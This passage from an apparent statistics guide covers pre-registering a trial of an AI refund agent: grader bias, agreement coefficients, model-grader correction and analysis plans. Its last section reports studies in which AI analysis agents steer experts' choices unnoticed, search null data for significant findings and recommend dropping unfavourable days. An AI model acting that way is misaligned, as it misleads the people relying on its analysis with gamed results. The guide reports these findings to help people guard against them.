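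A high index doesn't prove that graders recognized the agent by its style. If the agent is better and graders expect it to be, they will guess correctly from the quality alone. For a stronger test, the team takes decisions it already knows to be right or wrong, writes each one in both the agent's wording and a worker's, and randomly chooses which version a grader sees. Any difference in marks between the versions must then come from the wording or from chance.

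### When a grader is easier on the agent

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of right decisions that the grader marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong decisions that the grader marks wrong. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 for both the workers' and the agent's decisions, but specificity is 0.80 for the workers' and 0.70 for the agent's, because the agent's polished wording makes mistakes harder to see. Suppose also that the agent has no effect, and that 70 of every 100 decisions are right in both groups.

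| Per 100 decisions | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right and marked right | 70 × 0.90 = 63 | 70 × 0.90 = 63 |
| Wrong but marked right | 30 × 0.20 = 6 | 30 × 0.30 = 9 |
| Total marked right | 69 | 72 |

The agent appears to gain three percentage points, entirely because the 10-point gap in specificity applies to the 30% of decisions that are wrong.

The same grader can change the retailer's decision. An agent that raises accuracy by 2 points would appear to raise it by 4.2, just over the 4 points it needs to pay for itself. One that lowers accuracy from 70% to 65% would score 69%, the same as the comparison group. The retailer would see no fall, even though the real fall of 5 points is more than the 4 it had decided to accept.

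More data makes the grader's bias a bigger problem, because a more precise trial is more likely to detect that bias as a significant effect. With the planned 4,000 cases, an agent with no effect would produce a significant result about 32% of the time instead of 5%. In the larger design with a minimum detectable effect of 3.6 points, it would do so about 65% of the time. Random grading errors that affect both groups equally do less damage to the comparison, since they mostly hide real effects.

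If the team knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each group, it can undo the bias:

true share = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the agent group this gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.70, and for the comparison group (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70. The inputs are difficult to estimate because the team needs about 290 wrong decisions marked in each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.70. The correction's accuracy also depends on the test cases, which may be easier to judge than real ones.

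### The wording to register

The retailer's entry might read as follows:

> An outside body, named in Attachment E, will choose ten graders with experience of refund disputes. None has worked for the retailer or the developer in the past three years, and none graded the pilot. The retailer will pay the body a fixed fee before grading begins. The graders will mark each of the 4,000 decisions right or wrong, using the guide in Attachment D. They will see the request, the order history, the policy, the amount paid and a short reason, but no names or times. Each grader will receive cases from both groups in random order, on a form that does not show the group. No AI system will take part in the grading. Before the main grading, the graders will mark 290 wrong and 290 right decisions from last year, each prepared in both the agent's wording and a worker's. No grader will see both versions of a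 decision. The outside body will establish the correct answers beforehand and use the marks to estimate sensitivity and specificity for each wording. After the main grading, graders will guess the source of 400 randomly chosen cases. The graders will finish all their marks before anyone at the retailer or the developer sees any of them, and nobody will regrade a case because of the result. The main result will use the marks as given. Beside it, the report will show the corrected result, the graders' guesses and the share of refusals that the retailer reverses within 60 days. The same staff will decide appeals from both groups, without the agent. The outside body may publish its own account of the grading and may disclose any evidence that the retailer withheld from it.

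## Measuring how well graders agree

Even if the ten graders in the refund trial are independent and blind, they may disagree about which decisions are right. A worker's score then depends partly on who graded its decisions, and the trial needs more workers to detect the same gain. A registration should state how the team will measure agreement and what it will do if agreement is poor. It must name the specific measure, because common ones can produce very different results for the same grades.

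### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Suppose two graders mark the same 200 practice cases, most of them routine refunds.

| | Second grader: right | Second grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: right | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| First grader: wrong | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

The graders agree on 170 of the 200 cases, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But both mark most cases right, so they would often agree by chance. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this. Each grader marks 82.5% of cases right. If their marks were unrelated, both would mark a case right 0.825² = 0.6806 of the time and wrong 0.175² = 0.0306 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.711.

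kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.48

Kappa is 1 if graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. These two graders achieved just under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The standard error is roughly √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.087, so the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.31 to 0.65. Two hundred cases are therefore too few to tell poor agreement from fairly good agreement.

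### Why another coefficient gives 0.79

AC1, a newer coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. If π is the average share of cases that the graders mark as correct, Gwet's estimate is 2π(1 − π), or 2 × 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.289. AC1 is then (0.85 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) = 0.79.

The coefficients differ because Cohen and Gwet define chance agreement differently. Cohen assumed that both graders mark every case at random, each keeping to their usual share of right marks. Gwet assumed that graders guess on only some cases, as if tossing a fair coin, and used the balance of right and wrong marks to estimate how many. In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet concedes that chance agreement is loosely defined. When nearly all cases fall into one class, Cohen's estimate of chance agreement approaches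 1 and Gwet's approaches 0, so kappa falls and AC1 rises. If the two graders had agreed that 85 decisions were right and 85 were wrong, and still disagreed on 30, both coefficients would be 0.70.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog should breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the dogs passed. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to make passes and failures about equally common while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

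Supporters of AC1 see this sensitivity as a defect in kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports clinicians who agreed on at least 88% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. For one pair of them, kappa was 0.57 and AC1 was 0.76, and the paper treats AC1 as closer to the raw agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023) reply in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* with a worst case, in which two graders each mark 90 of 100 cases "right" and 10 "wrong" but never mark the same case "wrong". They agree on 80 cases, the fewest possible with those totals, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

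Vach and Gerke have the better argument for the refund trial, because the retailer most needs graders to recognise wrong decisions. In the practice cases, when one grader marks a decision wrong, the other agrees only 57% of the time (20 / 35), compared with 91% for right decisions. This weakness is not visible in AC1 and only partly visible in kappa, so the team should publish both percentages and the full table. It should also state which coefficient it will use before grading starts. Otherwise it could calculate both and report only the higher one, the AC1 of 0.79.

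### Several graders, missing grades and scores

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who both mark every case. The refund trial has ten graders, and each case will reach only one or two of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of newspapers and broadcasts, works with any number of graders and with missing grades. It is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

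*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains the calculation. The analyst pairs the grades within each case, gives each grade equal weight however many graders marked the case, and leaves out cases with a single grade. In the practice cases, the grades differ in 30 of the 200 pairs, a rate of 0.15. Of the 400 grades, 330 are "right" and 70 are "wrong", so two grades drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 330 × 70 / (400 × 399) = 0.289. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15 / 0.289 = 0.48, the same as kappa.

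Kappa and alpha differ when one grader is more lenient than the other. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the first grader marks the decision right and the second marks it wrong. Kappa rises to 0.50, although the grading has got worse, while alpha stays at 0.48. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa partly for this reason in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007). Alpha is the best choice for the refund trial because it works with ten graders and, like kappa, falls when graders can't agree on the rarer class.

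Alpha can also count small disagreements less than large ones. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how competitive a political challenger seemed in 40 newspaper articles, using a four-point scale, with 41 of the 200 possible ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76 with this weighting and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally. The registration should therefore specify how the analyst will weight disagreements. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted coefficients often suit the task better but are harder to interpret.

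For scores, such as a mark out of 100 for the wording of a customer message, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between cases. (The intra-worker correlation in the sample-size calculation is the same statistic, with workers in place of cases.) Suppose differences between messages contribute 60 units of variance, differences in graders' severity 20, and everything else 20. The "agreement" version divides by the total variance, giving 60 / 100 = 0.60, while the "consistency" version leaves out the variance from severity, giving 60 / 80 = 0.75.

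The consistency version is enough if every grader scores every message, because a severe grader then lowers both groups' scores equally. Otherwise, the team should register the agreement version. It should also state whether the figure describes a single grader's scores or an average across graders, since averaging three graders' scores would raise 0.60 to 60 / (60 + 40/3) = 0.82.

### Where the cut-offs came from

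Many papers describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch (1977) introduced these labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

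Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures began as a working rule in a 1960s study of violence on television, and no calculation shows that data become trustworthy at 0.80.

The practice grades are therefore "moderate" by one convention and unusable by the other. With AC1 they would be "substantial", but Vach and Gerke warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1. What counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, according to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York.

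A team should allow for sampling error when it compares alpha with its chosen minimum. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend estimating the probability that the true alpha is below the minimum. For the newspaper ratings, where alpha was 0.76, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Graders can agree because they share a mistake. If the marking guide omits a recent change to the rule on late returns, all ten graders may mark the same decisions wrongly, and alpha will be high.

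Suppose each grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 70% of decisions are right. If graders make their mistakes independently, the expected kappa is 0.48, which happens to match the practice cases. If they all make the same mistakes, kappa is 1, though 13% of their marks are still wrong. Training can also raise kappa without improving accuracy, because graders who discuss cases until they all mark alike may settle on the wrong answer.

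The team therefore needs some cases with known answers, such as the refund trial's 580 test decisions.

### How grading error shrinks an effect

When graders' random mistakes affect both groups equally, they make a real gain look smaller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for model graders that applies equally to people. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1.7, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true gain of 6 points appears as 4.2.

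The sample needed grows with the square of the shrinkage. Here the increase is (6 / 4.2)² = 2.04, so the retailer would need about twice as many workers. If it can't find them, the trial can detect only larger effects. Its minimum detectable effect is 5.7 points in the graders' marks, which corresponds to a true gain of about 8 points.

Random error favours the agent when the retailer wants to show that quality has not fallen, because it makes a fall look smaller. It is usually described as cautious only because it also makes a study less likely to find a benefit. The retailer will accept a fall of up to 4 points, but a true fall of 5 points would appear as 3.5 and pass. The retailer should therefore apply its 4-point limit to the corrected result, or tighten the limit on the raw marks to 2.8 points.

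### What to register about the graders

| Item | Entry for the refund trial |
|---|---|
| Training | One day on the marking guide, then 200 practice cases, each marked by two graders; about 30% of the decisions are wrong |
| Coefficient | Krippendorff's alpha, all disagreements equal, with a 95% interval |
| Minimum in practice | 0.65; below that, the outside body revises the guide and repeats the exercise with new cases, at most twice |
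| Cases graded twice | 800 of the 4,000, drawn at random, 400 from each group; graders don't know which |
| Disputes | A third grader who has seen neither mark decides; both original marks stay on file |
| Main result | First mark for every case |
| Reporting | Alpha and the full table of paired marks for each group |
| Shortfall in the trial | The team keeps all graders and cases, reports the shortfall beside the main result and does not claim that quality held up |

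The minimum alpha of 0.65 is based on how much shrinkage in the measured effect the retailer can tolerate. Graders with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would preserve 80% of a true effect. If their mistakes were independent and 70% of decisions were right, their alpha would be about 0.65. Alpha depends on the share of decisions that are wrong, so that share needs to be realistic in the practice cases.

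Grading 800 cases a second time takes about 67 hours and costs $6,000 at the experts' rate. If the graders agreed about as well as they did in the first practice round, the 95% interval for alpha would be about ±0.09 overall and ±0.12 within each group. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-coding software, gives a minimum of 139 codings to establish an alpha of 0.80 with two graders and four equally common categories. Studies with a rare category need more codings.

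If graders make mistakes independently, having a third grader settle every dispute would raise sensitivity from the 0.90 of a single mark to 0.97, and specificity from 0.80 to 0.90. A 6-point gain would then appear as 5.2. But the retailer would have to grade all 4,000 cases at least twice, at an extra cost of about $37,000. If it can afford to grade only the 800 twice, the main result should still use first marks throughout, so that every case is graded with the same care. Letting the two graders talk until they agree is cheaper, but the more confident grader's view may prevail.

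Reporting agreement by group can reveal a lower alpha in the agent group, which may mean that graders find the agent's cases harder to judge or just that more of its decisions are right. Graders with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would have an expected alpha of 0.31 if 90% of the agent's decisions were right, and 0.48 in a group where 70% were right. The tables of paired marks and the 580 test decisions help readers tell these explanations apart.

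The rule for what to do when graders agree too little matters most once results exist, because a team that is then free to remove an "unreliable" grader can drop the one whose marks lowered the agent's score.

### Checking and correcting a model grader

A team that uses a model grader should compare its marks with human marks on a random sample of the trial's own cases. An agreement coefficient alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the model is too lenient or too harsh. If a model marks all 2,000 cases in each group and humans also mark 200 of them, the team can combine the marks in two main ways.

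One method is the correction formula already given for human graders, which uses the model's estimated sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the model's marks and the human sample. They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, where the model marked 1,000 cases and humans marked 200. Intervals based on the raw marks almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

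The other is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human marks and uses the model to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the full set of cases. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes it for agents' multi-step work as well as for single answers. Suppose humans mark 70% of their 200 cases as correct. The model marks 75% of those same cases as correct but only 72% of all 2,000, which suggests that the work in the sample was slightly better than the work overall. The simplest version of the method estimates the overall share of correct cases as 70 + (72 − 75) = 67%. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, which is close to zero if the model is a poor grader.

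The table compares the methods for a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, when 70% of decisions are right. It treats the human marks as correct and ignores clustering by worker.

| Marks used in each group | Standard error of the share right | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human marks alone | 3.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Model marks corrected by formula | 3.7 points | 14.7 points |
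| Human and model marks combined with PPI++ | 2.4 points | 9.7 points |
| 2,000 human marks | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |

With this model, the formula does worse than using the human marks alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the formula to do better than human marks alone. PPI++ does better than the formula here, but 200 human marks and a model are still a poor substitute for 2,000 human marks. Even if the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the minimum detectable effect would be about 7 points.

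The grading model's error rates can differ between groups, so estimating them once to save money and using them for both can give badly wrong results. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. Mistral Large graded both, but it was much worse at spotting Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's and often rejected Gemma's correct answers.

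| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the raw error and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Only PPI++ clearly identified the better model, but it overstated the lead. In a second test, on mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader's measured quality did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. An agent and a human worker probably differ more in style than two language models do, so a field study should have a separate human sample for each group.

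Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the share of correct decisions in the human-marked cases differs from the share in the trial. The formula doesn't have this bias as long as the model's error rates are the same in both sets. The retailer could therefore use its 580 test decisions with the formula, but not with PPI++.

The usual confidence interval is also valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* notes, so the team can't keep adding human marks until the result is significant. It also shouldn't send people only the cases that look doubtful, unless it uses a method designed for that. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't influence which cases humans mark, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

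A correction can't make a model grader more accurate than the human marks it is based on. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes a different way to calibrate model graders, warns that its method inherits the flaws of the human marks and may fail for groups missing from the sample. For instance, if all 200 human-marked cases are in English, the retailer can't tell from them how well the model grades refund requests in Spanish.

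The retailer's entry for a model grader should name the correction method and commit to 200 randomly drawn human-marked cases per group, or more if the retailer needs greater precision. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and their sum minus one for each system, with intervals, and weakening the claim if the model grades poorly or grades the two systems differently. The entry should say how the claim would be weakened, for example by basing the main result on the human marks alone if the interval for sensitivity plus specificity minus one extends below 0.5 in either group.

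## Writing the analysis plan, with and without randomisation

The analysis plan should specify how an analyst will estimate the agent's effect from the graders' marks on all 4,000 refund decisions. *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, covers what a plan needs to include and recommends adding the analysis code.

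### The quantity to be estimated

A plan should begin with the estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to measure. "The effect on accuracy" is too vague, because it could be averaged over workers or over requests. Suppose half of a firm's workers handle 100 requests a week each and gain 10 points of accuracy from using an agent, while the other half handle 300 each and gain nothing. The average gain is 5 points across workers but 2.5 points across requests. If the firm needs a gain of 4 points to break even on the agent, it would keep the agent based on the first figure and drop it based on the second.

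The firm pays for the agent by the request, so it needs the second figure. In the refund trial, random routing gives every worker about the same number of requests, so the two figures should be close. A firm whose fastest workers take more requests should register the average per request.

### The model and its standard errors

The refund trial can use one row of data per worker and a simple regression:

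share right = a + b × agent + c × years of service + error

Here "agent" is 1 for workers assigned to the agent and 0 for the rest, and b is the estimated effect. Including years of service adjusts for one group having more long-serving workers by chance. The plan has to name such covariates, since even five candidates, each included or left out, allow 2⁵ = 32 different regressions.

Standard errors must match the unit of randomisation, which here is the worker. Analysing the data with one row per worker ensures this. Treating all 4,000 decisions as independent would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 16%.

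The usual formulas for standard errors are unreliable when a study randomises only a few teams or clinics. Randomisation inference avoids them. The analyst recalculates the result for every assignment the randomisation could have produced. The two-sided p-value is the share of those assignments that give a difference at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. Ten teams split five and five allow 252 assignments. Six clinics split three and three allow only 20, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers who calculate this minimum before registering can look for more clinics.

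EGAP's sample plan uses a one-sided test, which detects a change only in the hoped-for direction and lowers the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64. A team with a stake in the result should use a two-sided test when testing for a benefit, because a refund agent can easily make decisions worse.

### Exclusions, abandoned tasks and dropout

Olken advises researchers to keep the analysed data as close as possible to the actual observations. A safe exclusion rule depends only on things the agent can't affect, such as whether the retailer's own staff placed an order to test the website. A rule that excludes "chats in which the agent malfunctioned" is bad because it removes the agent's failures from the data.

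Abandoned tasks can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose 100 of the agent group's 2,000 sampled requests never receive a decision, and 76% of the decisions on the other 1,900 are right. Leaving out the 100 gives an accuracy of 76%, while counting them as failures gives 72%. If the comparison group finished everything and got 70% right, the agent's gain is 6 points under the first method and 2 under the second. The retailer should therefore sample from all the requests routed to each worker, finished or not, and count any request without a decision after seven days as wrong in both groups.

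The analysis plan also needs a rule for workers who leave early. For unanswered survey questions, researchers following EGAP's sample plan first test whether missing answers are related to the treatment. If they are, the researchers report extreme bounds, which assume the worst and best possible values for the missing answers. Otherwise, they fill the gaps with averages.

In a small trial, that test could miss dropout large enough to reverse the result. Suppose eight agent workers and four comparison workers leave before handling any requests. The difference in dropout isn't significant (p is about 0.23), so the sample rule would fill in the missing results and leave a measured gain of 6 points (76% against 70%) unchanged. But if all eight agent workers would have got everything wrong and all four comparison workers everything right, the agent would have lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. If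 the reverse were true, it would have raised accuracy by 10.7 points.

Nobody expects a worker to get every decision wrong, so the retailer can also register a narrower range. If the missing workers would have got between 50% and 90% right, the gain lies between about 3 and 8 points. The team should report these bounds whatever the test shows and fix the accuracy range in advance, because narrowing it later can make the result look firmer.

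### Subgroups

Suppose the agent raises accuracy by 7 points among recent hires and 3 points among veterans, with 50 recent hires and 50 veterans in each group. The difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The retailer therefore can't conclude that the agent helps only new staff, even though the effect is significant for recent hires and not for veterans.

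The plan should name each subgroup comparison and commit the team to testing whether the effect differs between the subgroups. This test needs a lot of data. The refund trial can detect an average effect of 5.7 points, but it can detect a difference in effect between two equal halves of the workforce only if that difference is about 11 points or more.

Subgroups must be defined by features fixed before the agent acts, such as whether a request is about a late delivery, which can occur in both the agent group and the comparison group. "Requests the agent settled without help" is not a valid subgroup, because the agent's own actions determine which requests qualify and the comparison group has none.

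### Early looks at the results

If the agent makes no difference, and the retailer checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check. This is lower than the 23% that five separate trials would give, because each check reuses the earlier data. The chance rises to about 19% with ten checks and about 25% with twenty.

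Group-sequential boundaries raise the threshold for significance so that all the looks together have a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows the two best-known versions, with thresholds in standard errors.

| Look | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| Second | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Third | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| Fourth | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
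| Fifth | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Increase in maximum sample for the same power | | 23% | 3% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early. O'Brien and Fleming's is usually the better choice for a study of an agent, because it reduces statistical power only slightly and requires an overwhelming result to stop early, when novelty may still be influencing the workers.

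The table assumes that each look adds the same amount of information. In the refund trial, the first quarter of the cases would supply about 41% of the final information, because later cases come from the same workers. An error-spending function handles uneven looks by fixing how much of the 5% the team may use by the time it has a given share of the information. Software then converts those amounts into thresholds.

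Companies that test changes to websites often want to look every day. They can use always-valid intervals, which Johari and colleagues developed for this purpose. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one moment fixed in advance. With an always-valid interval, there is a 95% chance that every interval from the first look to the last contains it. A common version extends this far on each side of the estimate:

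√[ (V(V + τ²) / τ²) × ln((V + τ²) / (0.05² × V)) ]

V is the square of the current standard error, and τ is a constant the team registers, set to roughly the size of effect it expects. At the end of the refund trial, with a standard error of 2.02 points and τ set to 4, the interval would be ±6.2 points instead of the ordinary ±4.0. That is a large loss of precision in a trial with 200 workers, though it can be acceptable for a website with millions of visitors.

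The retailer doesn't need either method for accuracy, because its graders finish before anyone sees their marks, but a year-long trial in schools might need one. Extending a trial because the result is nearly significant also counts as an extra look at the data. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta checks for this in its own online experiments.

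### When to stop the agent for safety

Somebody has to look at harm during the trial even if nobody looks at benefits. Olken notes that medical trials often check for unexpected harm midway and may stop if they find it. For the refund trial, a monitor who works for neither the retailer nor the developer could review appeals and fraud reports every day. The plan might read:

> The monitor will stop the agent on any day with eight or more serious errors in the agent group. The monitor will also stop it at once if it pays a refund above its limit or shows one customer's details to another. The monitor will not share error counts with anyone who can change the agent unless the agent has been stopped.

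Suppose the agent group would normally make two serious errors a day. Chance alone would trigger the rule about 3% of the time over the four weeks. If the agent quadrupled the error rate, the rule would stop it within three days about 91% of the time. If the agent doubled the rate, the rule would typically take about two weeks to stop it, so a limit on the weekly total is worth adding.

Stopping a study early for harm doesn't raise the chance of falsely finding a benefit, so the main test needs no correction for it. But the plan has to rule out restarting with a repaired agent and reporting only the second attempt.

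### Keeping room for discovery

The economists Fafchamps and Labonne propose that an outsider split the sample when a team wants to explore one part and test on the other. The researchers hand over their data, explore the half they get back, and see results for the other half only after a journal has accepted the paper.

Splitting the sample makes effects harder to detect, especially in a small trial. If the retailer set aside half its workers for exploration, the minimum detectable effect in the other half would be about 8 points. Anderson and Magruder, also economists, suggest a hybrid in which researchers register their most important hypotheses and use the split for the others. When they applied it to Casey and colleagues' data from Sierra Leone, the conclusions changed. The retailer could test accuracy on all 200 workers and use the split only for questions such as which workers benefit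 most. It should split by worker, because a chance pattern would look confirmed if the same worker's cases appeared in both halves.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) uses two registrations for models that make forecasts. Researchers register the question, the outcome and the measure of success before they fit any model, then register the chosen model before they run it once on untouched data. Before the first registration, they may check for missing or miscoded values, but not for relationships with the outcome. The same two steps would suit an operator that wants to predict which requests an agent will get wrong.

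The analyst can also write and test all the code on scrambled data. Somebody else shuffles the group labels among the 200 workers, so any apparent effect is due to chance. Running the code on 1,000 such shuffles is a good test of it, since about 50 should give a significant result at the 5% level. If about 160 do, the analyst has probably treated decisions by the same worker as independent.

Olken describes a similar arrangement in drug trials, where researchers may finish the statistical part of a plan after data arrive, as long as nobody has separated the data by group. Hiding the group labels may not be enough, because times and fields that only the agent fills in could reveal the group, so whoever scrambles the data should remove those too.

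Plans still go wrong, and EGAP reminds researchers that they can amend one at any time. A public log shows readers whether the team changed its plan before or after it saw results. Here are three invented entries for the refund trial:

| Day | Change | Reason | Results the team had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Two workers left the department, and their requests up to that day still count | Reorganisation | None |
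| 19 | The agent was offline for five hours, and those requests stay in the agent group | Fault at the developer | None |
| 74 | Extra analysis without day 19 | A manager asked for it | The main result |

The first two are harmless. The third is exploratory, and the report should give it less prominence than the planned result. The team should make each entry on the day of the change, because reasons written down later tend to sound better than they did at the time.

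### When an AI does the analysis

Many analysts now give this work to an agent, which then makes some of the choices that a plan is meant to settle in advance. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how far experts go along with those choices. Fifty causal inference practitioners used Anthropic's Claude Code to assess whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

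Participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences in levels or compare changes over time
- whether to cover all member farms or only enrolled ones
- whether to weight by farm or by production

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

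| Registered question | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option participants chose on the four decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

Participants chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it didn't, a difference of 72 points. The direct effect on the final recommendation wasn't significant, but 50 people are too few to rule out a large effect. In an exploratory analysis, the four assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so asking analysts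 how much they relied on AI won't reveal much.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, points out that the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. That matters little for an effect as large as 72 points. The greater limits are that the study used one task with synthetic data, that participants were new to the subject, and that the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side. But ordinary agents have preferences too. When the researchers did not tell the agent what to favour, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

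The retailer can still use AI in the analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the same study, reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. A plan should settle all four decisions anyway, and if the analyst registers them before opening the agent, the agent's preferences can influence far fewer choices.

#### Searching for significance

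An agent can also try many analyses and pick a significant one. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests without being asked, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

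People may ask for such searches outright. At Meta, Daley and colleagues found users asking an agent whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether it could justify removing an inconvenient date. In some sessions the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days. Meta now audits completed sessions for this.

Reading the final report is a weak safeguard. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents told to hold opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions from the same data. Each fitted 100 models and reported one. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and in a sample of 40 reports, most human reviewers agreed on 31. Similar differences remained when the researchers fixed the estimand, so specifying the estimand without the model isn't enough. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so the retailer could buy 100 for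 less than the cost of two hours of an expert grader's time.

Even a one-sentence hint can affect an agent's conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked agents whether a signal could predict investment returns. One agent reached a positive conclusion 32% of the time when a sentence in its instructions said the signal was very unlikely to work, and 61% of the time when the sentence said earlier research supported it.

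In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to favour results that supported the hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates but reversed one agent's verdict. A plan should therefore fix how the team will draw a conclusion from the estimate, as well as how it will produce the estimate.

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction for analyses that an agent has chosen. The team resets the agent and runs it again on many random subsamples of the data, then checks whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks good:

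corrected p = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × u)

Here f is how often the agent picks the same analysis again in favourable subsamples, where that analysis gives a p-value at or below the original, and u is how often it does so in the other subsamples. If the original p-value is 0.03, f is 60% and u is 20%, the corrected p-value is about 0.085, and the result is no longer significant. If f and u are equal, the p-value stays the same.

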